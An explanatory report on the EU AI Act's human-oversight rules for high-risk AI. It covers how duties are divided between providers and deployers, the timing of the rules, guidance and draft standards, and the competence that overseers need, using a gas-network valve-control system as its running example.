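# Human oversight of high-risk AI: the skills it requires and the division of duties between providers and deployers

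## What is human oversight of a high-risk AI system?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people supervise the system while it runs and can correct or stop it when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. The Act is the Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts few or no duties on most other AI. High-risk systems fall between these extremes, and firms may sell and use them only under this and other strict requirements.

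The European Commission's public *AI Act* overview says such rules are needed partly because people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether the system treated a job applicant or benefit claimant unfairly. Systems that control physical equipment pose a more direct risk, since a failure can injure people.

### The system, its provider and its deployer

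Suppose a company that distributes gas to a city buys an AI system from a software supplier. The system reads pressure sensors along the pipes, predicts dangerous build-ups and closes valves to prevent them. Staff in the company's control room supervise it.

The legal terms fit this case easily. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, which reproduces the amended wording, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. An ordinary safety valve that closes whenever the pressure passes a fixed limit falls outside the Act because it infers nothing.

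The supplier is the provider, the firm or body that develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. It need not charge for the system. The gas company is the deployer, the firm or body that uses the system under its own authority. The overseers are the people in the control room whom the company assigns to supervise the system. If the company built the system itself for its own pipes, it would be both provider and deployer.

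A deployer can also become a provider after buying a system. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a non-binding text released for consultation in May, this happens when the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the gas company had bought a general forecasting tool and connected it to the valves, it would have taken on the provider's duties.

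### Two routes to high-risk status

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, the use that the provider describes in the instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation. The provider makes this assessment itself, and national authorities supervise it. Providers may therefore be tempted to understate what their products are for. In its draft, the European Commission tries to prevent this by stating that a provider that advertises a system as suitable for almost anything cannot avoid the high-risk rules just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service.

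One way an AI system can qualify as high-risk is through Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, and the pages of its Austrian counterpart, RTR, give these areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and vocational training, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The list covers software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people for credit. It also covers the gas company's system, because the infrastructure entry includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, as well as in road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. If a system in a listed area poses no significant risk of harm and meets certain conditions, the provider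 may treat it as not high-risk, but must document that assessment before putting the system on the market.

An AI system can also be high-risk under Annex I, which lists the Union's product safety laws, including those on toys, lifts, medical devices and pressure equipment. Machinery was also covered this way until July 2026, when it moved to a separate regime. The AI Act Service Desk's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, a Commission help page, sets out two conditions that must both be met. The AI system must be a listed product or a safety component of one, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it meets the rules. Since the 2026 amendment, an assessment no longer counts if it is required only because of risks unrelated to health or safety, such as radio interference that endangers nobody.

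### What makes something a safety component

For both products and infrastructure, much therefore depends on the meaning of "safety component". The current definition comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026. A component of a product or of an AI system qualifies if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property, which gives it a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property, whatever its purpose.

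The lawmakers said they were worried that the old definition was unclear and could cover more systems than the risks justified. Recital 7, part of the explanatory preamble, therefore lists functions that are not safety functions: user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience, and quality control unrelated to safety. An AI system also does not have a safety function merely because it is inside a regulated product.

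The amendment narrows the category less than the list suggests. It kept both grounds from the old definition and added only a clause on what a safety function is. A new paragraph in Article 6 excludes systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of the functions just listed, but the next paragraph brings back any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The AI Act Service Desk gives the example of an AI system that times the closing of lift doors. Its provider may intend only to make the lift efficient, but a malfunction could injure a passenger, so the system is a safety component. A system that recommends music in a connected toy meets neither ground, so it is not a safety component.

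The gas company's shut-off system qualifies because of its purpose. A demand forecast that only helped the company buy gas cheaply would not qualify. If the same forecast set the pressure in the pipes without human intervention, it would seem to qualify on the wording of the second ground, and the supplier could not change that by calling it an efficiency tool. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives clearer infrastructure examples. It counts an AI system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not one that manages trouble tickets.

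### What oversight is for

The core provision is Article 14 of the EU AI Act (current text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Its first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the second paragraph, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether they arise from normal use or reasonably foreseeable misuse. An example of such misuse would be a control room leaving the system on automatic during repairs, a use the supplier never intended.

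Oversight has this aim "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements". Those requirements include risk management, the quality of training data, technical documentation and cybersecurity. By the time the system reaches the gas company, the supplier should have trained it on suitable data and protected it against attack. The controller is there mainly for the risks that remain, such as those from a pattern of pressure unlike anything in the training data. The words "in particular" mean that oversight also covers other risks.

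Oversight is harder than it may sound because the risks that reach the overseer are largely those the provider's engineers could not remove. The Act divides the work of dealing with these risks between the provider, who designs the system for oversight, and the deployer, who finds the people to oversee it.

### Approving decisions and watching over them

Writers on AI often refer to a "human in the loop" or a "human on the loop", but they use the terms loosely. Article 14 contains neither term. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a causal distinction based on whether the process would still produce a decision without the person. If it would not, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the process continues by default but the person can prevent or change the result, the person is on the loop and works as a switch.

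The gas company's control room could use either arrangement. In one, the system recommends closing a valve, and the valve stays open until a controller clicks "approve". In the other, the system closes the valve by itself, and the controller can override it. A system that announces it will close the valve in thirty seconds unless somebody objects still gives the controller a switch, because the process runs if nobody responds. Baum and Laux note that the well-known scale of automation levels published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000 presents the move from approval to veto as just one more step towards machine authority, although it gives the person a different kind of role.

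The approval arrangement can provide no oversight, even though it looks like the safer of the two because nothing can happen without a person. Suppose the controller receives several hundred recommendations in a shift and clicks through every one. Each valve movement depends on a click, but wrong recommendations get the same click as right ones, so the pipes end up exactly as they would have if the system had acted alone.

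Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, makes this more likely. It can lead a controller to accept the system's reading of a pipe even when the gauge on the wall shows a different value.

For Baum and Laux, an overseer must be both systematically prepared and in a position to consciously monitor the system and intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. They contrast Article 14 with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, which concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing". Under that wording, having a person merely sign off on a decision might be enough to take it outside Article 22, whereas Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They leave open how much risk reduction counts as "substantial", and say there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

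A person whose approval is needed before the process can continue is also part of that process, and may find it hard to be critical of work that is partly their own. Sometimes no other overseer is available. In that case, Baum and Laux suggest either having somebody else review the overall pattern of decisions or designing the system to show where the operator's judgement departs from an independent benchmark. At the gas company, an engineer outside the control room might review the logs every week. Baum and Laux concede that neither remedy entirely removes the conflict.

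Monitoring is limited mainly by the time people have to intervene. A controller can stop a valve that takes a minute to close but not one that shuts in a fraction of a second. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's automatic emergency brake, which acts too fast for anyone to correct it. People can instead set limits in advance on what the system may do, or study its behaviour afterwards and adjust the system. Both are forms of corrective control, though neither corrects the decision that has just gone wrong.

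Baum and Laux offer their scheme as conceptual analysis, not as an interpretation of the Act's terms, and it fits the Act awkwardly in one respect. They hold that an overseer, as overseer, is never a necessary step in making a decision, but Article 14 uses approval as a safeguard for remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance by features such as the face. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some police, migration, border and asylum uses. Baum and Laux could reply that these two people hold both roles at once, which their scheme allows. Either way, approval can serve oversight when the people who approve actually check what they are approving.

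### When the rules apply

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the gas company's, and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards and official guidance that firms needed were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing systems. They argued that keeping the original date would have put the rules' effective start at risk and raised compliance costs without good cause.

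The standards matter because a system that conforms to a harmonised standard, one cited in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, describes how the standards were delayed. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026 and concerns quality management in firms that provide AI systems. The rest were still in development, so a supplier designing control-room screens that autumn had no harmonised standard on human oversight to work from.

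Even after the new dates, many systems will stay outside the rules. The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, and the European Parliament and Council made clear that this exemption applies to a whole type and model. If the supplier sells its first shut-off system in November 2027, it can go on selling identical ones for years, and a gas company that buys one in 2030 will have no duty under the high-risk rules to oversee it. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

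## How does the AI Act divide oversight between provider and deployer?

Under the AI Act, the provider decides what oversight a high-risk system needs and describes it in the instructions for use, which the deployer must follow. Oversight at a gas company that deploys such a system therefore depends heavily on a document its own staff probably had no part in writing.

### What the provider must supply

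Article 14(3), in the current text on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A system may need one or both of two types of measure. Under point (a), the provider identifies a measure and, "when technically feasible", builds it into the system before selling it. Under point (b), the provider identifies the measure before the sale and the deployer implements it.

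An override button beside each valve on the controller's screen falls under point (a), as does a software limit that prevents the system from cutting off a hospital's only supply line. The supplier can also write a rule that two controllers must be on duty whenever the system runs on automatic. That rule falls under point (b) because only the gas company can staff the shift.

One of the AI Act's two routes already has the provider specify oversight measures and the deployer implement them. A reform could make this the normal route, or the only one. Article 14 does not rank the two routes, but Article 9, on risk management, favours design. The provider must reduce risks through design as far as it can, add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A provider that could easily have programmed the hospital limit, but put a warning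 in the manual instead, would find that hard to defend under Article 9.

Article 14(4) lists what the finished system must enable overseers to do:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it in a safe state.

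The provider must deliver the system "in such a way that" overseers can do these things, as appropriate and proportionate. It does not have to ensure that anyone at the gas company actually knows how to do them. If the screen shows the pressure clearly and the stop function works, the provider has largely done its part, even if nobody has taught the night controller to use them.

VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), guidance from the German electrical engineering association, describes oversight as a risk control that the provider must implement and verify within its risk management system. The provider must also include an assessment of the oversight measures in the technical documentation, which is for the authorities. The deployer will normally see only the instructions for use.

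Under Article 13, those instructions must describe the oversight measures, including any technical aids for interpreting the output, and state how accurate the system is and which foreseeable circumstances could make it dangerous. If the supplier never tested the shut-off system on pipes under repair, the control room should learn that from the instructions.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the full text. The gas company must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The next section discusses what competence is necessary.

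The company must then monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. Its controllers might notice, for example, that the system sometimes mistakes the normal fall in demand at night for a leak and closes a valve. If the company has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the supplier or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that checks products on the market). After a serious incident, it must tell the supplier immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months in most cases.

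The duty to suspend use assumes a good deal of skill, because overseers have to recognise when the instructions themselves are inadequate. Firms with weak overseers are the least likely to notice this.

Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities when implementing the measures the provider has indicated. The gas company can choose which controllers oversee the system, how to arrange their shifts and whether to train them in-house, but it cannot drop a measure.

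Article 26 does not explicitly require a deployer to have its system overseen. Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at the Polish firm Wardyński & Partners, calls this an essential defect of the Act in *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle. Read literally, Article 26(2) might specify only who should oversee the system if the deployer chooses to have oversight. The freedom in Article 26(3) could support that reading. So could the special rule for remote biometric identification, which expressly requires two people to check a match and might therefore be an exception.

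Wojdyło rejects the literal reading. He argues that deployers must apply the oversight measures because the instructions must describe those measures and deployers must follow the instructions. He adds that Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights and to describe how they implement oversight, and that requiring this description makes sense only if they have to implement oversight. The recitals also treat oversight as necessary for safety.

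His conclusion is more plausible than the alternative, under which a gas company could leave the control room empty without breaking any rule. But the argument from the instructions works only if the supplier included oversight measures in them. If the supplier did not, the company must still assign competent people under Article 26(2), who would have little guidance on what to do.

### What the division leaves open

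Point (b) covers only the measures that the provider identified before the sale. Suppose the controllers discover after six months that they cannot tell a failed sensor from a real drop in pressure, and that phoning a field engineer would settle the question, a measure the provider had not thought of. The Act has no procedure for a deployer to add its own measures to the provider's list.

The Act does provide a way to pass the information back to the provider. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines post-market monitoring as the provider's work of collecting and reviewing experience with its systems to see whether they need corrective or preventive action. The gas company can report the sensor problem, and the supplier can revise the instructions. In the meantime, Article 26 does not stop the company from introducing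 the phone call as a house rule, as long as it does not conflict with the instructions, but it does not clearly oblige the company to do so unless the danger is serious enough to require suspension.

Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, analyse the text that negotiators agreed in early 2024, which divides oversight duties as the final Act does. They approve of placing responsibility on the two parties best able to ensure oversight, the provider technically and the deployer organisationally. However, they stress that the deployer always depends on the provider's groundwork. If the provider chooses the wrong measures or builds them badly, the deployer is less able to oversee the system, however good its staff are.

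Sound instructions can also be impractical for a particular deployer. For example, the provider may require two trained controllers on every shift when the gas company has only one at night. Article 26(3) does not allow the company to run the system with one controller, because that would breach the instructions. The company can hire another controller, switch the system off at night, or ask the provider for a different measure, though Article 26 gives it no right to insist on one.

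Article 9 should make such mismatches rarer, because the provider must give "due consideration" to the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of deployers and to the likely context of use. Griesel and Matschak consider this duty fairly easy to meet. The provider seems to need only a reasonable assessment, not an investigation, so it can design for the customer it considers typical. The two authors argue that providers should fit the measures to the competence deployers are likely to have, and doubt that such a flexible rule suits high-risk systems. Their doubt seems justified, particularly when the deployer is a small firm, since a provider's idea of a typical customer may come from its largest ones.

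The Act also does not define "technically feasible". A supplier might claim that it cannot let controllers intervene because a valve must close within a second of a sudden pressure rise. The gas company might reply that a ten-second delay would be easy to program for slower pressure changes. Even if they agree on the engineering facts, they may disagree about whether a measure that makes the system slower or more expensive is feasible.

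Wojdyło thinks a system with irreversible effects can satisfy Article 14(4)(d) if the overseer can decide in time not to use it. If the provision always required a way to reverse the output, nobody could lawfully sell such a system. His reading requires that a person be able to assess each action before it takes effect, which he concedes may be very difficult in systems that manage critical infrastructure. He generally thinks providers should adapt their systems to the Act, even if this makes the systems somewhat less efficient. On that view, a loss of speed would not by itself make a measure infeasible, but neither he nor the Act specifies how much loss is too much.

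In practice the provider makes the first decision, and a market surveillance authority may review it later. A deployer that disagrees can complain to the authority under Article 85, but has no procedure for settling the dispute with the provider unless their purchase contract includes one.

Griesel and Matschak find two smaller points unclear: how many qualified overseers a deployer needs and whether it may give the task to an outside firm. Recital 73, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* reproduces, suggests that outsourcing may be allowed, because it lets the two people who check a biometric match come from "one or more entities". If outsiders can do that work, a small gas distributor could probably share trained overseers with a neighbouring one, provided they have real authority over the system they oversee.

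### When a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer that changes unsuitable oversight tools itself risks becoming the system's provider, because under Article 25 a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on that role.

According to the definition Osborne Clarke reproduces, a substantial modification is a change made after the sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. Article 14 is one of those requirements, so a change to the oversight tools alone can count as a substantial modification.

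If the gas company's IT department removes the supplier's confirmation step because the controllers find it tedious, recommendations will go straight to the valves, and the system may no longer comply with Article 14. In that case, the company becomes the system's provider and would have to meet the design requirements and have the system assessed. The original supplier would stop being the provider of that system, but would generally have to cooperate and give the company the information and technical access it needs.

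Putting a second controller on the shift does not change the system, so it carries no such risk. A new alarm screen that reorders the system's warnings is harder to classify. It might improve oversight, or it might hide a warning that the supplier relied on when it assessed the system. A cautious company will leave the screen alone, even if its engineers could design a better one. The supplier can reduce the problem by planning for local adjustments in its initial assessment, for example by letting customers set alarm thresholds within a tested range. Changes within that range would then not be substantial modifications.

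### How the deployer's share grew

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) already distinguished oversight measures that the provider builds into the system from those that the provider identifies and the deployer, then called the "user", implements. Its Article 29, the forerunner of Article 26, required users to follow the instructions and monitor the system, but left them free to organise their own resources.

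No article of the proposal required users to choose competent overseers. Only recital 48 mentioned competence, calling for measures to guarantee that overseers had the necessary competence, training and authority. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not impose duties by themselves. Recital 48 also included this guarantee among the measures the provider should identify, although the provider does not employ the overseers.

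The member states' governments began to separate the two roles in January 2022. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a compromise text from the French Presidency, reworded the opening of Article 14(4). The Commission had required oversight measures that enabled people to understand and control the system. The new wording required the provider to deliver the system to the user in a way that enabled those people to do so. The Presidency said it wanted to clarify that the technical requirements fell on the provider and to keep them from becoming excessive. In a footnote, it added that a new version of Article 29 addressed some comments about the user's role.

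The duty to assign competent overseers moved into an article in 2022. Article 29(1a) of the Council of the EU's negotiating position, adopted that December, required users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The position also added a right to complain to the market surveillance authority and a separate article, the forerunner of Article 25, on when other firms take over the provider's responsibilities.

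The European Parliament went further in June 2023. It replaced "user" with "deployer" and, as Griesel and Matschak describe, proposed that deployers implement human oversight in accordance with Article 14 to the extent that they control the system. Deployers would also have had to ensure that overseers were competent, properly qualified and trained, and had the resources they needed. The Council had already moved competence from the recital into the articles six months earlier, and the phrase "competence, training and authority" in the final law comes from the Council's text. Griesel and Matschak credit the Parliament with this move, but their comparison leaves out the Council's amendments.

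The negotiators dropped the Parliament's broader duty. The final text kept the Council's rule and added "as well as the necessary support", which may come from the Parliament's demand for resources. It also requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they follow the instructions, whereas the 2021 proposal only required them to follow the instructions.

The negotiators could reject the Parliament's clause without making oversight optional, because it would have tied deployers to Article 14 itself, much of which only a system's designer can fulfil. The rejection still complicates Wojdyło's argument, because the clause was close to the express duty to oversee that he finds missing from the Act. A deployer could read too much into the rejection and argue that the negotiators left that duty out on purpose.

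Some of the provider's duties became lighter as the deployer's share grew. The 2021 proposal required that overseers be able to "fully" understand the system's capacities and limitations, whereas the final law requires that they be able to properly understand the relevant ones. The Parliament also wanted providers to ensure that overseers were aware of automation bias. The negotiators replaced this with a duty to ensure AI literacy, a general knowledge of AI, among the provider's own staff and people working on its behalf. Griesel and Matschak find the change sensible because a provider can instruct only people within its own sphere. As a result, the gas company is mainly responsible for teaching controllers not to trust the shut-off system too readily, with whatever help the supplier has put into the screen and the manual.

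The 2021 sentence about competence is still in the preamble, now as recital 73, and under it the provider's measures should still guarantee that overseers are competent. VDE accordingly tells providers to ensure that overseers have the right skills and authority. A provider cannot do this inside a deployer's firm. The recital's wording makes practical sense if the provider states in the instructions what qualifications overseers need, and the deployer then finds or trains people who have them.

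The Digital Omnibus left both routes in Article 14 unchanged, but it may alter how duties are divided for regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Under a new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit how Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 apply where product safety law gives equal or better protection. It must specify the cases by 2 August 2027. Those articles include the provider's oversight duties but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. A hospital might therefore keep all its duties under the AI Act while the maker of its device followed medical device law on some of the same points.

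### What the Spanish guideline assigns to each side

The most detailed official division of tasks comes from Spain's AI supervisory agency. AESIA (2025) developed its guide to human oversight with firms in a pilot scheme for testing AI systems under supervision. The guide is not binding, and AESIA planned to update it after the Digital Omnibus. For each oversight measure, it specifies who does what:

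| Measure | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Builds the technical measures | States what its business process requires and runs acceptance tests |
| Interface | Supplies it | Uses it to supervise the system |
| Governance | Runs its own governance model and writes guides for the deployer | Adapts the model to its own organisation |
| Forced errors | Builds a test mode that produces deliberate mistakes | Runs it before launch and in training, and studies how staff respond |
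| Level of autonomy | Builds the mechanisms for each level | Chooses the level and sets the procedure |

Providers and deployers can work together on automation bias by using the forced-error mode. In AESIA's example, a system for an insulin pump deliberately proposes the wrong dose for a patient with abnormal blood values. The doctor has to spot the mistake, mark it and enter the correct dose. Only the provider can easily build such a mode, but it relies on the deployer to put its own staff through it. AESIA restricts it to test environments because a deliberate mistake in a live system could cause a real one. A gas company could use the same method with a false leak.

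AESIA suggests more work for the deployer than the Act requires. It lists 32 documents, of which the provider would write 20, the deployer 11, and both together one. In eight of its documents, the deployer would specify what the system must do about matters such as risk management, data and cybersecurity. Article 26 requires none of these eight. AESIA seems to have in mind a customer that orders a system built to its own specification, as a public authority might. A small firm that buys a finished product cannot specify much, and may have nobody who can write the documents.

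The last row of the table fits the Act least well. Under Article 14(3), the provider identifies the oversight measures before the sale and matches them to the system's level of autonomy. The deployer can therefore choose that level safely only from options the provider has already assessed. AESIA's division works if the provider offers both an approval mode and an automatic mode and specifies the oversight for each. A gas company that invented a third mode might become a provider under Article 25.

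### What the draft European standard covers

A European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is also in preparation. AESIA and VDE refer to it as part of EN 18229-1 because it used to share a document with logging and transparency. The drafters have since split that document, and the May draft of Part 1, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging.

Judging by its table of contents, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the oversight draft, addresses several questions the Act leaves open. One clause covers measures that the deployer implements, with headings on the conditions for using them, their documentation and "limitations on residual risk". Such conditions could make it harder for a provider to replace an engineering solution with an instruction in the manual. Other headings cover the time available to react, overload,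 and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The draft also groups oversight into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review, so it does not require a person to approve every output.

It also has headings for training material and instructions for use. VDE expected the standard to have providers state in the instructions which technical and organisational measures the deployer needs and how competent its overseers must be. The gas company could then get a list of qualifications from its supplier, where the law requires only "necessary competence".

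The standard is still a draft, which DIN published on 7 August 2026 and opened for comment until 7 October. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC (2025), had adopted an exceptional, temporary measure the previous autumn to speed up their work on AI. They still have to settle the final text of this part, which will create a legal presumption of conformity only once it is cited in the EU's Official Journal.

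Even then, providers will get most of the benefit. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British edition, is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to its scope statement. The presumption covers the requirements for the system itself, including Article 14, but not the deployer's duties under Article 26. A supplier will be able to cite the standard as evidence that people can oversee its shut-off system, but the gas company will have to show by other means that its controllers are competent to oversee it.

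## What must the overseer know and be able to do?

Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act does not define these four terms or mention a degree, a certificate or a technical profession. How much an overseer must know therefore depends on the system and the task. Someone who oversees software that sorts job applications needs different knowledge from a controller at a gas company, and neither necessarily has to know how to build an AI model.

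### What the four terms mean

Because the Act lists competence and training separately, one probably cannot replace the other. A controller with thirty years' experience of the pipes may never have learned how the shut-off system behaves, and a new recruit who has passed the supplier's course may be unable to tell a leak from a faulty sensor. On this reading, neither should oversee the system alone.

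Authority is the power to act on one's own judgement, for example to reopen a valve or switch the system off without first asking a manager. Support, the vaguest term, plausibly covers technical help, adequate staffing and enough time, though the Act does not specify these.

In the preamble, *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers* (ai-act-law.eu) describes the necessary competence as "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy, training and authority". This treats training and authority as parts of competence, whereas Article 26 lists them separately. The words "in particular" also imply that competence includes more than AI literacy, but the recital does not specify what else.

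Some lawyers read a stricter requirement into the Act. In *Better together*, an article on oversight and fairness, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) infer from the Act's provisions on AI literacy that overseers at every level must have adequate technical knowledge, experience, education and training. The wording of Article 4 hardly supports this. It requires firms to consider their staff's technical knowledge as a starting point when choosing literacy measures, but sets no minimum level of knowledge.

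The Act also does not specify how a firm should prove that its overseers are competent. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025), a position paper, describes possible tests for oversight, from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist might record that a controller attended a course, while an experiment would have to measure whether the controller catches the system's mistakes.

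### Why the law seems to demand technical experts

Article 14(4) lists five things that a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do. This is a duty of the provider, but a person can use these abilities only with the right knowledge. For the gas company's shut-off system, that knowledge might look like this:

| The overseer must be able to | The gas controller has to know |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it | Which sensors it relies on, which conditions mislead it and how it normally behaves |
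| Stay aware of automation bias | That people tend to accept its recommendations, and when to check a gauge first |
| Interpret its output correctly | What a "leak probability" of 80% means and how often such warnings are right |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | What else could explain the reading, and what happens if the valve stays open |
| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | How to run the network manually, and which valves nobody should reopen quickly |

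The skills in the first and third rows resemble those in a data scientist's job description. An AI model's limitations depend on its training data and design, and a stated probability of 80% is of little use to an overseer who does not know whether about 80% of such warnings turn out to be right. A firm reading Article 14 might therefore conclude that it has to hire engineers.

But the wording requires overseers to understand only the "relevant" capacities and limitations, and the system must enable them to do so "as appropriate and proportionate". A controller who knows that the system misreads the pressure during pipe repairs knows a relevant limitation, even without knowing what in the model causes it. The provider must also design for the people who will do the work. If only a statistician could interpret the supplier's screen, the screen would probably be at fault, since the supplier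 should have expected ordinary controllers to use it.

### Five kinds of competence

The table lists several kinds of knowledge, and few people have all of them. The most familiar is knowledge of the task. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an oversight framework written by researchers in computer science, psychology, law and other fields, uses air traffic control as one example. Controllers know the traffic patterns, how different aircraft perform, the constraints of the local airspace and the effects of weather, which lets them recognise a bad route recommended by an AI system.

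Experience with a task may not be enough to judge AI advice about it. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Andrews quotes Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economics institute ZEW, who gives the example of judges. They have long training in their own field, but Walter says little research exists on how to improve the way they assess AI advice.

An overseer therefore also needs to know the system's limits. Gaube and colleagues give another example, hiring software that transcribes recorded video interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor audio causes transcription errors, particularly when the applicant's first language is not English, and these errors can lower the score. A hiring manager who knows this can check the audio quality, ignore the score and assess the applicant independently, even with no knowledge of speech recognition.

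Statistics matter because error rates are easy to misread. Suppose the gas company's system checks 10,000 pressure readings a day, of which one, on average, comes from a real leak. It detects 99% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of normal readings. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then:

(0.99 × 1) / (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 9,999) ≈ 0.01

About 99 of every 100 alarms are false. A controller who has heard that the system is "99% accurate" may believe that nearly every alarm is real and shut off gas to thousands of homes unnecessarily. After a hundred false alarms, a controller may also ignore the real one. Controllers need to know what further evidence would show whether an alarm is real, such as a reading from a second sensor on the same pipe. Gaube and colleagues similarly describe monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers clues until they justify intervening. The amount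 of evidence required should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If a missed leak is far worse than an unnecessary shutdown, the controller should act on weaker evidence.

Overseers must then know how to intervene safely, because stopping an AI system does not always stop the danger. Air traffic controllers cannot pause an aircraft in flight, and a new route that avoids one conflict may create another. At the gas company, a controller might correctly recognise the AI system's alarm as false but cause an accident by reopening the valve at once. If the pilot flames in older boilers went out while the supply was off, unburned gas could escape into people's homes.

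The fifth kind of competence is judgement about rights and fairness. It matters most when a system assesses people, but the gas company might need it too, for example if its system kept cutting off the same poor district first.

### Oversight as a means to fairness

Corrêa and colleagues connect oversight with fairness in three ways. Overseers may correct bias and so prevent discrimination. They can also be held legally accountable, whereas an AI system cannot bear liability. And they can bring empathy to a decision. If a pupil does badly in exams, software that applies one fixed standard would only record the poor marks, but a teacher may find out that the pupil has been looking after younger siblings and offer an extended deadline or another form of assessment.

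The three authors argue that overseers need to know the context to prevent discrimination, including which groups the system affects and where. The deployer has to supply this knowledge, because the provider often cannot see how each customer uses its product. But the provider chooses the oversight measures, and Corrêa and colleagues criticise the Act for not requiring the two to cooperate on them. They want providers and deployers to discuss the measures before the system is first used.

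Even an overseer with good contextual knowledge can miss discrimination that is visible only across many decisions. A recruiter may see nothing wrong with any single rejection, even though the system rejects applicants from one group far more often than equally qualified applicants from another. Finding that pattern requires data on the whole pool of applicants and someone who can analyse it.

Empathy can also conflict with equal treatment. A teacher may extend a deadline for a pupil whose troubles she knows about but not for one who kept quiet about theirs. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can itself introduce bias. An overseer with discretion therefore needs rules for using it and probably has to write down the reasons for each exception.

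Corrêa and colleagues doubt that explanations from the system will solve these problems. People often treat the presence of an explanation as evidence that the system is competent, without following the reasoning. The researchers recommend training on more psychological biases than the automation bias that Article 14 mentions. A deployer could also tell overseers to make their own assessment before looking at the AI's output. But if the provider's software shows the output first, the deployer cannot easily apply that rule, however well it trains its staff.

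### Authority and time

Even a well-trained overseer needs authority and time. According to Corrêa and colleagues, human supervision becomes meaningless when people lack the formal authority to overrule the system or the time to assess its output. They trace the need for authority to data protection law. The EU's data protection regulators distinguished meaningful oversight from a "token gesture" by asking whether the person had "the authority and competence to change the decision".

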